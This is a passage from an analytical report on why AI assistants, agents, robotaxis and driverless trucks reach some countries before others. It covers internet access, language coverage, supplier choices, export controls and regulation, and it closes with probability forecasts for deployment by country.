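| People who use the internet, 2025 | 23% | 94% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | 60% | 4% |

ITU (2025) puts internet use at 36 percent in Africa, 70 percent in the Arab States, 77 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and around 90 percent in Europe and the Americas.

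Some people who count as online can afford very little internet use. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 percent of the average person's budget in low-income countries, or nearly half of what is left after food. Typed questions use little data, so price is a bigger obstacle to AI that works with voice, images or video. Governments can lower some of the costs of getting online. The World Bank reports that mobile handset purchases in Kenya more than tripled after the country removed its 16 percent tax on them.

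The rate of AI use in the Global North is 1.8 times that in the Global South, but only 1.3 times among people who are online. On a logarithmic scale, internet access accounts for about 55 percent of the gap. Microsoft also reports that 70 percent of internet users in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 percent in the South. Relative to the number of people who are online and have those skills, the South has slightly more AI users than the North. These calculations do not establish causes, because schooling and office work may produce both digital skills and AI use, and Microsoft's estimates already include an adjustment for internet access.

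Internet access explains only about a quarter of the gap in AI use between high-income and low-income countries, measured on a logarithmic scale. Mahler and colleagues found that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. People in high-income countries are also about four times as likely to be online, so the gap per person is roughly 200-fold. These figures cover one assistant and are based on website traffic, so they may miss people who use the app.

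Among rich countries, access to electricity and the internet explains almost none of the difference in AI use. Japan and Norway both have near-universal access, yet Norwegians are twice as likely to use AI. For the poorest countries, access will remain an obstacle for years. In the least developed countries, 34 percent of people use the internet, a share that grew by 7.4 percent in 2025. Even if that growth continued, these countries would take about ten years to reach the current level of the Arab States.

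### Does a country need its own data centres?

Ordinary users don't need a data centre in their own country. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second. The model usually takes much longer to write its answer.

In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, middle-income countries 23 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent, according to Mahler and colleagues. Computing for AI is concentrated in even fewer countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15 percent in China, though the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Neither country leads in the share of people who use AI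 assistants.

Location matters more to governments, banks and hospitals that must keep their data in the country. India's central bank, for example, has required companies to store payment data in India since 2018. An organisation under such a rule can use a foreign company's data centre inside the country, if there is one, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. A single server with eight AI chips can serve an organisation with hundreds of staff, so the country doesn't need a large AI industry. It does need reliable power, people who can maintain the system and permission to buy the chips, which American export controls can block. The need for domestic computing is therefore fairly easy to meet, and it affects institutions much more than the public.

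### Roads, maps and weather

A robotaxi company builds much of its own infrastructure. A fleet of 100 electric cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day and using 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, would need 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 750 kilowatts if it charges in eight hours. Most large cities can supply that, although the company may wait a long time for a grid connection. The company doesn't need public chargers across the country, which may be one reason KPMG's infrastructure pillar predicted early robotaxis only moderately well.

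Within the area a robotaxi serves, clear lane markings and working traffic lights make driving easier for its software. A mobile connection lets staff in a control centre help a car that is stuck. The car makes its driving decisions on board, because at 50 kilometres an hour it travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

Many robotaxis also rely on a detailed map. To make it, the company sends out sensor-equipped cars with human drivers to record the streets, then builds a three-dimensional map that marks lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, often to within a few centimetres. While driving, the robotaxi compares its sensor readings with the map to work out exactly where it is. The map also shows where to look for a traffic light hidden by a lorry. The company has to repeat this work in every new city and update the map when the streets change.

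Systems trained end to end need less of this preparation. A single neural network learns from recordings of driving to turn camera and other sensor data directly into steering and braking. It detects lanes from that data and can follow an ordinary navigation map. In 2025 the British company Wayve drove its system, with a safety driver, in 90 cities in 90 days, which would have been very hard if it had needed a detailed map of each city first. A company still has to show that the car is safe without a driver, and that can be harder with one large network because engineers can't inspect each step of a decision separately.

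Rain and snow can hide lane markings and scatter the light from laser sensors. Dry weather probably helped Phoenix, Dubai and Abu Dhabi get driverless cars early. But Wuhan has heavy summer rain, and Waymo has since opened in Denver, where it snows. Bad weather is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, though it still makes early deployment less likely in Norway and Finland.

For delivery drones, poor infrastructure can even be an advantage, since bad roads were part of the reason Rwanda wanted them.

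### Do people use AI less if it works badly in their language?

Language models learn mostly from text, so they are weaker in languages with little text online. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then comparing the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used in training. English makes up 41 percent of the archive and Dzongkha, Bhutan's national language, 0.0001 percent. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in text brings roughly the same improvement, so a million more pages help a language with little text far more than they help German.

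The strongest models now lose fairly little performance in many smaller languages, while open-weight models often lose much more. The table shows results from three tests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests translation out of English and back through a series of languages, *DeepSEA* (2026) tests reading comprehension in Southeast Asian languages, and *HealMed* (2026) tests written answers to medical questions.

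| Test | Model | Languages with plenty of text | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, out of 100 | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 |
| Translation, out of 100 | GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 79.0 | 27.8 |
| Reading comprehension, out of 100 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 (English) | 81.7 |
| Medical answers, out of 5 | GPT-5.4 | 4.31 | 4.35 |

*HealMed* also includes medical questions with fixed answers, for which doctors checked every translation. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more text. They still got at least 79 percent right, while none of the nine open-weight and specialised medical models got more than 60 percent. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese, but 28.9 points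 lower in Zulu. Some open-weight models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but for now a health ministry that runs an open-weight model to keep records in the country may get much worse answers in Zulu than a citizen using ChatGPT.

People seem to use a language less when AI handles it badly. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. Most languages in which models scored below about 65 on a test of knowledge and reasoning appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use rose with performance. African languages averaged 41 and hardly appeared, and many Africans wrote in English instead. The pattern looks like a threshold, but high-scoring languages also tend to come from richer countries with more internet users, which may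 explain some of the difference in use.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate the effect of language from that of wealth. In countries whose main language is low-resource, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the difference was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8. Language would then explain about a fifth of the original gap. The result is fragile because two of their four methods gave intervals that just included zero. The study also assigns each country a single main language, so it counts Chad as high-resource and Burkina Faso as low-resource, although French has long been the language of government in both. Such errors tend to hide real differences, so the true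 effect could be larger.

Evidence from South Korea and Japan suggests that better language coverage helps AI adoption but isn't enough. On the Korean university entrance exam, Microsoft reports scores of 16 for GPT-3.5, 75 for GPT-4o and 100 for GPT-5, and Korean use of AI grew quickly as the models improved. But the government was also promoting AI, and a craze for cartoon-style images brought in millions of new users. In Japanese, GPT-5 scored 87 percent on a difficult knowledge test, slightly above its 85 percent in English, yet people in Japan still use AI less than people in most rich countries.

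### Local driving data

Driving data helps a company train its system and show that it is safe. For training, the valuable recordings are of rare events, such as a child running after a ball or a driver going the wrong way. If a particular event happens once every million kilometres, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would encounter it about 11 times a year, while a fleet of 3,500 would encounter it about 380 times.

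A company entering a new country also needs examples of local road signs, priority rules and driving habits, but it may not need many, because experience from elsewhere seems to carry over. Wayve reported in 2025 that its system, developed in Britain, performed as well in the United States after about 500 hours of American driving. Baidu and WeRide similarly brought systems developed largely in China to the Emirates.

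Proving safety takes far more driving. If a car has never caused a death, the distance needed to be 95 percent confident that its death rate is below a given level is:

distance = −ln(0.05) / death rate

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 60 cars in Singapore might drive 3.6 million miles a year, so it would need about 76 years. A small country therefore has to accept evidence from abroad or judge safety by more common, less serious crashes.

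Mapping and data-export rules can stop companies from using their data across borders. In 2022 China's natural resources ministry classed the recording of road data by automated cars as surveying, which foreign companies can do only through a licensed Chinese partner. China also requires companies to store important vehicle data in the country and pass a security review before exporting it. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla could not send its Chinese training video abroad and that the American government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla had instead used publicly available videos of Chinese streets. Such rules can delay foreign companies and give domestic ones a lasting advantage at home, but they don't put driverless cars on the road in a country without a capable company of its own.

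### Government data

Chinese facial recognition companies provide the best evidence that government data helps AI firms. Police forces hold large amounts of surveillance video, and a company that works for them may be able to train its software on the footage. The company can then use the improved software in products for shops, banks or offices.

Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched these companies with public records of government contracts. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), written with Andrew Kao, they found that companies produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before. That increase could come from the money or prestige of a contract as well as from the data. Their *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) therefore compares contracts that gave access to different amounts of data, using estimates of how much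 video each police force could collect. Companies' commercial software output rose substantially more after contracts with forces that had a lot of video than after contracts with forces that had little.

The design makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to money, though police forces with many cameras may also be more demanding customers. The result concerns how many products companies develop, and a country could have productive companies without being the first to use their products. In this case the police were among the first users, so the contracts that supplied the data also put the technology into use. Other governments hold data that could play a similar role, such as national health records, but these give a developer no advantage until a hospital system shares them.

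## How much depends on the companies and governments that supply the technology?

Companies that make driverless cars usually launch at home, then choose a few foreign cities from those that allow them. The leading robotaxi operators are American and Chinese, and the United States and China were the first countries with paid driverless rides. The United Arab Emirates was third, using Chinese technology. Suppliers matter less for AI assistants, which reach most countries at once, but suppliers still exclude some countries, delay some features and use their strongest models before anyone else can.

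### Operators start at home

Waymo's whole public service is in the United States. New services in early September 2026 brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas became the 15th. Expanding to new American cities has become easier. S&P Global notes that Waymo needed four years to get up and running in Arizona but only 14 months in Atlanta and Austin. The company would lose part of that advantage in a foreign city, where it would face new road rules, regulators and unfamiliar streets.

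Chinese operators have also grown mostly at home. Baidu has put its cars in about 20 Chinese cities, and WeRide is concentrated in Guangzhou. Pony.ai, the third large operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, almost nine times the size of San Francisco.

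In 2020 a forecaster could have ignored readiness and ranked countries by whether a leading operator had its headquarters there. The United States and China would have tied for first, with the other 28 countries in KPMG's readiness index tied below them. This ranking would have put 83 percent of pairs of countries in the right order, compared with 68 percent for KPMG's index. But the result depends on picking the right two countries. Israel, Britain, Germany and South Korea also had well-funded self-driving companies, and adding them to the top group lowers the figure to 76 percent.

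A home government can also stop its own companies. Chinese regulators froze approvals for several months in late 2024 after complaints that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Robotaxis Race Waymo to Take Driverless Cars Global*. Another freeze followed the Wuhan outage of March 2026 and lasted until July (San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Baidu's service in Wuhan, its largest, shut down for four months and resumed only in some suburban districts. During the shutdown, Baidu began road tests in Switzerland and London (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Baidu had agreed to both projects before the outage, and the shutdown didn't delay them.

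### Where they went next

| Operator | Home market | Abroad, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 American cities | Tests in Tokyo; plans for London and, in 2027, Munich |
| Baidu | About 20 Chinese cities | Paid driverless rides in Dubai; tests in Switzerland and London |
| WeRide | Guangzhou and Beijing | Paid driverless rides in Abu Dhabi and Dubai; supervised service in Singapore and near Zurich; plans for Madrid |
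| Pony.ai | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing | Driverless trial for invited passengers in Zagreb; tests in Manchester; plans for London |

The Chinese companies expanded to the Gulf before Europe. WeRide had just over 100 robotaxis in Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Dubai in late 2025 and wanted more than 500 in 2026 (WeRide earnings call, 2025). It had about 400 in the Middle East by the end of July 2026 and about 600 three months later. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

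Dry weather, good roads and willing governments helped draw Chinese robotaxi companies to the Gulf. Taxi drivers there are also mostly guest workers with little political influence, according to Paul Gong, an analyst at the bank UBS cited by Claims Journal. In China, drivers' complaints had just helped to freeze permits. The companies also faced almost no competition in the Gulf, because American companies were busy at home.

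Robotaxis also bring in more revenue per car abroad. WeRide supplies the driving system and remote support there, while local partners buy the cars and run the fleet. This lets WeRide expand without spending much of its own money, which matters because it lost 310 million yuan on revenue of 321 million in the third quarter. Roughly a quarter of its cars are abroad, but they bring in nearly all its robotaxi revenue, about 25 times as much per car as those at home. Some of that revenue probably comes from partners paying for vehicles and technology, so the gap in fares is smaller. Pony.ai uses a similar model abroad and says it concentrates on cities with high fares.

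High costs also help to explain why robotaxi companies are going to Switzerland, which S&P Global names alongside the Emirates as a place where replacing drivers saves money sooner. Because Switzerland is outside the EU, a company there deals with one national roads office and a canton. The roads office backed WeRide and Uber's plan for Zurich, according to Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026). Baidu's Swiss partner is PostBus, the national bus company. Singapore, where WeRide works with Grab, reserves taxi driving for its own citizens, so it can't hire guest workers as drivers the way Dubai does.

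From these places the Chinese companies have spread across Europe. By November WeRide was doing business in 13 countries and held licences in nine (凤凰网, *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026)). Denmark, announced in August, was its sixth country in Europe (AsiaOne, *China's WeRide enters Denmark, extending European footprint* (2026)). A country on such a list may have no more than an agreement and a few test vehicles. In Madrid, WeRide provides the technology, Uber provides the customers and a company called AVOMO manages the fleet (Monika, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (2026)).

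According to S&P Global, Waymo put off the EU because some countries were slow to write rules for driverless cars. Waymo changed course in 2026 and set up subsidiaries in several European countries that summer (Holt 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*). The order in which driverless cars arrived in Europe therefore partly reflects when suppliers turned to the region, with Chinese companies doing so before Waymo.

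### Closed markets

American and Chinese operators can't easily enter each other's countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned new passenger cars whose automated-driving or connectivity software comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, whose cars began reaching dealers in 2026, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. The ban covers commercial operation as well as sales, so it shuts Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai out of the American robotaxi market. WeRide and Pony.ai had tested in California before the rule.

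China's restrictions on mapping and on exporting driving data make it just as hard for foreign companies to enter its market. The two groups therefore compete directly only in third countries, whose governments can choose between them.

McKinsey asked industry experts how the technology stack, meaning the combination of sensors, chips and software behind automated driving, would divide by region. Seventy-four percent expected China to have a stack of its own. Within that group they disagreed about Europe:

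| Scenario | Share of all experts |
|---|---|
| China separate, the United States and Europe share one | 35% |
| China, the United States and Europe each have their own | 26% |
| The United States separate, China and Europe share one | 12% |

McKinsey's question covered driver assistance as well as robotaxis, which may be why the third scenario got so little support. For robotaxis alone, that scenario looks more likely than 12 percent, since the services already running near Zurich and in Zagreb, and the one planned for Madrid, all use Chinese systems. Europe could still exclude those systems later. S&P Global expects European rules on personal data, cybersecurity and mapping to be a particular problem for Chinese companies, and several EU countries restrict foreign access to sensitive geographic data.

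### Chips and the Gulf

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a plan that would have sorted every country into three tiers and limited how many chips the middle tier could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated with governments one at a time. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, an older chip, case by case, while still barring sales of newer chips.

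The Gulf states benefited from this approach. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. G42, an Emirati company, is building it, and OpenAI is to use one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, provided both meet security requirements.

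These agreements affect who can host AI more than who can use it. The Emirates already led Microsoft's ranking in 2025, when the campus was still under construction. The chips may matter more for governments and firms that want to run many AI agents on data they won't send abroad, since that takes far more computing than answering a population's questions.

### Which countries AI companies leave out

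OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and Anthropic does not offer Claude, in mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba or North Korea. American sanctions account for some of these restrictions. China also restricts access itself by requiring chatbots for the public to pass a government review. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers who connected from unsupported countries.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies anywhere in the world from using its services if they are majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. It argued that governments in those regions could force the companies to share data, and that the companies could use Claude to build competing models. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore loses access while other firms there keep it, a difference that a national ranking would miss.

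Europe has had everything eventually, but some products came late. Besides the cases of Google and Meta, four show the range:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 month |
| Apple's AI features on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
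| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that it said could force it to open its devices to rivals in unsafe ways. Anthropic and OpenAI said little about their own delays. All of these delays lasted less than a year.

### The strongest models stay inside first

A company's own staff are the first to use its new AI models, so the strongest models reach their makers' country first, usually the United States. This head start can last months, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023.

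Dependence on suppliers may be growing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

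If companies kept such models internal, the adoption lag that ChatGPT seemed to have ended would return for the most capable systems. A few thousand employees in and around San Francisco would have them, while every other country and almost all Americans waited. Published rankings would not show this because they cover only public products. The effect would appear in what the companies produce, especially in how fast they improve their own models.

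### The open-weight route

A country that a supplier refuses to serve can still download an open-weight model. The publisher can't switch the model off there later, although it can refuse permission to use it. Meta refused permission in September 2024, when the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. It had blamed the decision on Europe's "unpredictable" regulation.

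The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. A country that relies on them would therefore lag by months, much less than the gap of years between countries in deploying robotaxis.

Nobody can reliably count the downloaded models that people run on their own machines. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* offers an indirect measure, the share of AI assistant use that goes to DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models. It estimates that share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. In several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda, the share was 11 to 14 percent, far higher than in most of the West. DeepSeek's assistant is free, and Microsoft also credits partnerships with companies such as Huawei for its spread in Africa.

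These people mostly used DeepSeek's own app, so the figures show where its model is popular, not where organisations run it themselves. Microsoft also has little data from China and Russia. Even so, the countries at the top are the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve. The American companies' absence seems to have affected which assistant people there use more than whether they use one.

### Do suppliers just follow demand?

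Suppliers may have little influence of their own and go where customers are rich and rules are permissive. If so, a forecaster who knew the demand and the rules could ignore the companies. The United Arab Emirates is a good test case because it had money, a willing government and no leading operator of its own.

Dubai first chose an American supplier, Cruise, and gave it an exclusive agreement to run robotaxis from 2023. After a crash in San Francisco and General Motors' withdrawal ended Cruise, Dubai signed with Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai in early 2025. Paid driverless rides began there in 2026, about three years after Cruise was due to start.

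Demand and policy in Dubai hardly changed in those three years, so they can't explain the delay. A crash and a boardroom decision in the United States caused part of it. Dubai might have waited anyway, since Cruise's technology may not have been good enough, but Dubai's readiness didn't determine the date.

Investing in a supplier does not guarantee that it will deploy its technology in the investor's country. Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $2.3 billion investment in Waymo in 2020, but Waymo still had no service in Abu Dhabi six years later.

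But the objection is right about what happened next. Dubai replaced Cruise quickly because it was an attractive customer, and the same Chinese companies were also talking to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Riyadh has similar weather, wealth and guest workers, but its service was just starting, with safety operators, a month before Abu Dhabi's cars began running without them. Once a supplier was willing to sell to the region, the Emirati government's head start, including the licence WeRide had held since 2023, probably decided which country came first.

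A country that buys its technology abroad is exposed to its supplier's problems elsewhere. After California's freeway ban, Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in every other state too, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). A fault in shared software could also stop a supplier's cars in several countries at once. Having both WeRide and Baidu reduces this risk for the Emirates, and a joint venture of Mercedes-Benz, the Chinese company Momenta and the Emirati operator Lumo plans another service in Abu Dhabi, according to TechSpot.

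The Emirates would most likely still have no paid driverless service without the Chinese companies, because no American operator had opened one abroad by early December 2026. If the Emirati government had not been enthusiastic, the Chinese companies would probably have gone to the Gulf anyway and started in Riyadh.

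## What order should be expected for the next AI systems?

Rich countries with many office workers will probably use AI agents most. China will probably have the most robotaxis and humanoid robots, and the United States the most driverless trucks on highways. Published forecasts agree that China and the United States will lead on robotaxis but seldom rank the countries behind them. For those countries, asking what each still lacks is more useful than adding up its strengths.

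### Published forecasts for robotaxis

Forecasts of the world's robotaxi fleet in 2035 differ almost ninefold. Hagenmaier and colleagues at BCG expect between 700,000 and 3 million vehicles. The bank Macquarie expects more than 3 million, according to Gasgoo's *Macquarie*. Counterpoint Research's *Robotaxis Have Proved They Can Drive. Can They Scale?* (2026) gives 3.6 million. Goldman Sachs expects about 6 million in its *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026). The fleet in 2025 was 7,000 to 8,000 vehicles.

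BCG's base scenario also gives figures by region. The last column divides them by population.

| Region | Robotaxis in 2035 | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 850,000 | about 600 |
| United States | 350,000 | about 1,000 |
| Europe | 120,000 | about 200 |

China has the most cars, but the United States has more per person. Either could count as first.

These totals require companies to expand much faster than they do now. Hagenmaier and colleagues say an operator entering a city adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with BCG, forecasts large fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. Three operators in each of 80 cities, each adding 300 cars a year for ten years, would have 720,000 cars, a little over half of BCG's total of 1.3 million for the three regions. BCG expects the pace to increase.

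Goldman Sachs' higher figure depends partly on cheaper supervision. The bank assumes that one remote operator, who now oversees six cars, will oversee 26 by 2035. The savings would matter most where wages are high.

Regulation after a serious crash is a larger uncertainty. The World Economic Forum forecasts that 4 percent of new private cars sold in 2035 will have Level 4 automation. It estimates that a technical breakthrough would raise that share by 3.5 percentage points, and that strict regulation after major incidents would lower it by the same amount, almost to zero.

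Forecasters disagree most about poorer countries. The experts surveyed by McKinsey expect robotaxis to take three to seven years to become widely available in all regions. Hagenmaier and colleagues think that emerging economies, with their cheaper drivers and weaker infrastructure, may have to wait until after 2040. Both could be right if McKinsey's experts count Africa and Latin America as reached once a few services operate in their richest cities.

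Words such as "widely" and "large scale" also make these forecasts hard to score. FutureSearch's forecast for Waymo in London is much easier to check, because it specifies one company, one city and a paid driverless ride.

### Adding scores or waiting for the last condition

A readiness index adds up a country's scores, so excellent roads can make up for having no company that wants to launch there. Suppose an index gives up to nine points for each of four factors. One country scores 9, 9, 9 and 0, and another scores 6 on all four. The first ranks higher, with 27 points to 24. But if the zero is for companies that want to launch, the first country has no robotaxis, while the second might have some.

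A gate rule avoids this. A system arrives in a country when the last of four conditions holds:

arrival date = latest of (willing supplier, permission, paying use, infrastructure)

Each term is the date when that condition first holds. A willing supplier is a company that has a working system and wants to launch it in the country. Permission means the last permit needed for real service, not for tests. Paying use means that someone will cover the cost, whether a passenger, a government or an investor. Infrastructure needs to be good enough only in the area served. The rule is a way of organising the evidence from phones, drones and driverless cars, not an established model, and it still needs to be tested on countries whose outcomes are unknown.

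The rule also makes forecasts more cautious. If each of the four conditions has a 70 percent chance of holding by 2030, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 24 percent (0.7⁴). In practice the conditions tend to hold together, since a government that wants robotaxis tends to attract suppliers as well as issue permits, so the true figure is between 24 and 70 percent.

### Three worked cases

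| Condition | Robotaxis in the Netherlands | Robotaxis in the Emirates | AI agent sold over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing supplier | No launch plan known from a leading operator | WeRide and Baidu | Nearly everywhere on release day |
| Permission | Rules aimed mainly at trials | Granted | Seldom needed |
| Paying use | Likely, because drivers are expensive | Yes, with government backing | Depends on wages and office work |
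| Infrastructure | Ready | Ready | Ready where people work on computers |

The Netherlands ranked first and then second in KPMG's last two rankings because it did well on the conditions that were easiest to measure. But it lacked a supplier, because the leading operators chose other places in Europe. An announcement from Waymo or WeRide would change the Dutch forecast at once, while better roads or more chargers would not make a launch happen sooner.

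In Abu Dhabi, where WeRide already had a licence, the last step was to run without safety staff, which required both a good enough system and the regulator's consent. Dubai had to replace its first supplier, Cruise. It helped that fierce competition and scarce profits in China were pushing Chinese operators abroad, according to S&P Global's *Chinese robotaxi companies dominating Middle East* (2025).

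For an AI agent sold over the internet, the gate rule predicts the same arrival date for nearly every country. The main exceptions are countries the company excludes and those where a data protection authority intervenes. A forecaster then has to rank countries by how intensively they use the agent, which the rule does little to predict.

### Where the gate rule would have failed

In 2020 the rule would not have picked out the Emirates, which had no leading operator of its own and no public agreement with Baidu or WeRide for robotaxis at scale. It would have favoured the United States and China, much like a ranking by company headquarters. The rule is most useful a year or two ahead, once suppliers have announced where they want to deploy.

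Reading "paying use" strictly would also have led to a wrong forecast for trucks. Goldman Sachs estimates that a driverless truck cost $8.56 a mile to run in the United States in 2025, against $2.55 for a truck with a driver, and expects driverless trucks to become competitive there in 2028. American companies started driverless deliveries in 2025 anyway, because investors covered the losses. In most places, robotaxi operators also charge less than their rides cost. Pony.ai may be an exception, since IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen, reports that its revenue per car covers the cost of the car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

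The rule also cannot predict whether a service will succeed after it arrives. Mobile money succeeded in Côte d'Ivoire but did not at first succeed in Burkina Faso.

People can also disagree about which condition is missing. Counterpoint Research blames London's delay on Transport for London's missing guidance, although no company had completed the vehicle listing either. With hindsight, people can always name some missing condition, so the rule is a real forecast only if the forecaster records the state of each condition in advance.

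### AI agents in office work

At the end of 2028, the ten countries that use AI agents most per working-age person will very likely all be rich (about 90 percent). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates will probably both be among them (75 percent). The percentages given for all five systems are judgements, not model outputs.

The United States ranks 21st for assistants and will probably rank higher for agents (65 percent). Firms buy agents to reduce the hours of work they pay for, American wages are high, and American employers encourage AI use more than European ones do. A ranking would have to include company accounts to test this forecast. If the United States still came 20th or lower in such a ranking, employers would matter less than the forecast assumes.

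India could be an exception to the link between high wages and early AI adoption. Its outsourcing companies sell office work to foreign clients at prices tied partly to foreign wages, so an AI agent could be worth buying there even though local pay is low. If India overtook several rich countries in use per person, forecasters should give less weight to income and more to the kind of work a country sells.

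### Robotaxis

The countries most likely to follow the United States, China and the Emirates are those where an operator is already driving on public roads. The table gives a rough chance that each will have a paid service, open to the public and with no staff on board, by the end of 2028.

| Country | What is still missing | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Driverless rides for the general public in Zagreb | 80% |
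| Saudi Arabia | Removal of safety operators | 80% |
| Singapore | Removal of safety operators | 80% |
| United Kingdom | Vehicle listing, operator permit and local consent | 75% |
| Switzerland | Removal of safety drivers | 70% |
| Germany | Mapping, testing and approval in Munich | 65% |
| Spain | Approval to run without supervision | 60% |
| Japan | A launch decision after tests in Tokyo | 55% |
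| Netherlands | A supplier and permission | 25% |
| India | A supplier, permission and a paying use | Under 5% |

If these chances are about right, five or six of the first eight countries will have a service by then. Several could easily be late together, though, because WeRide supplies the technology in Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Spain, and one serious failure of its system could delay all four. The order would look wrong if the Netherlands or Norway launched before most of the first eight, or if a poor country launched before Germany.

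China will probably have the largest robotaxi fleet in 2035 (80 percent), and the United States will probably have more robotaxis per person (70 percent). China has published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027 and gives companies a clearer route from testing to commercial service, according to Counterpoint Research. A freeze on new licences like the one in 2026, but lasting a year or more, would make China much less likely to lead.

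### Driverless trucks

The United States leads in deploying driverless trucks on highways, while China leads in deploying them in mines. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, the largest American operator, had driven 440,000 miles on ten driverless routes across the southern states by June 2026. A freight carrier has agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

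Its rival Kodiak had about 35 trucks, mostly hauling oilfield sand off-highway. In September it was aiming for driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, and its written case that the trucks are safe was 93 percent complete (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). On 1 December it was still approaching that launch (Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026)).

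Chinese figures are harder to compare because many "autonomous" trucks still involve a driver. KargoBot, a spin-off from the ride-hailing company Didi, runs convoys in which a person drives the first truck and driverless ones follow (The Driven's *Electric trucks in China have already ditched diesel*, 2026). Trucks that use Inceptio's system keep a driver on board, but on one 800-kilometre route a single driver now does work that used to take two trucks and four drivers, according to IDTechEx. Pony.ai had about 200 trucks in November 2025 and expects to deploy another 500 to 1,000 heavy trucks over two to three years (*Scaling Autonomous Freight*, 2026).

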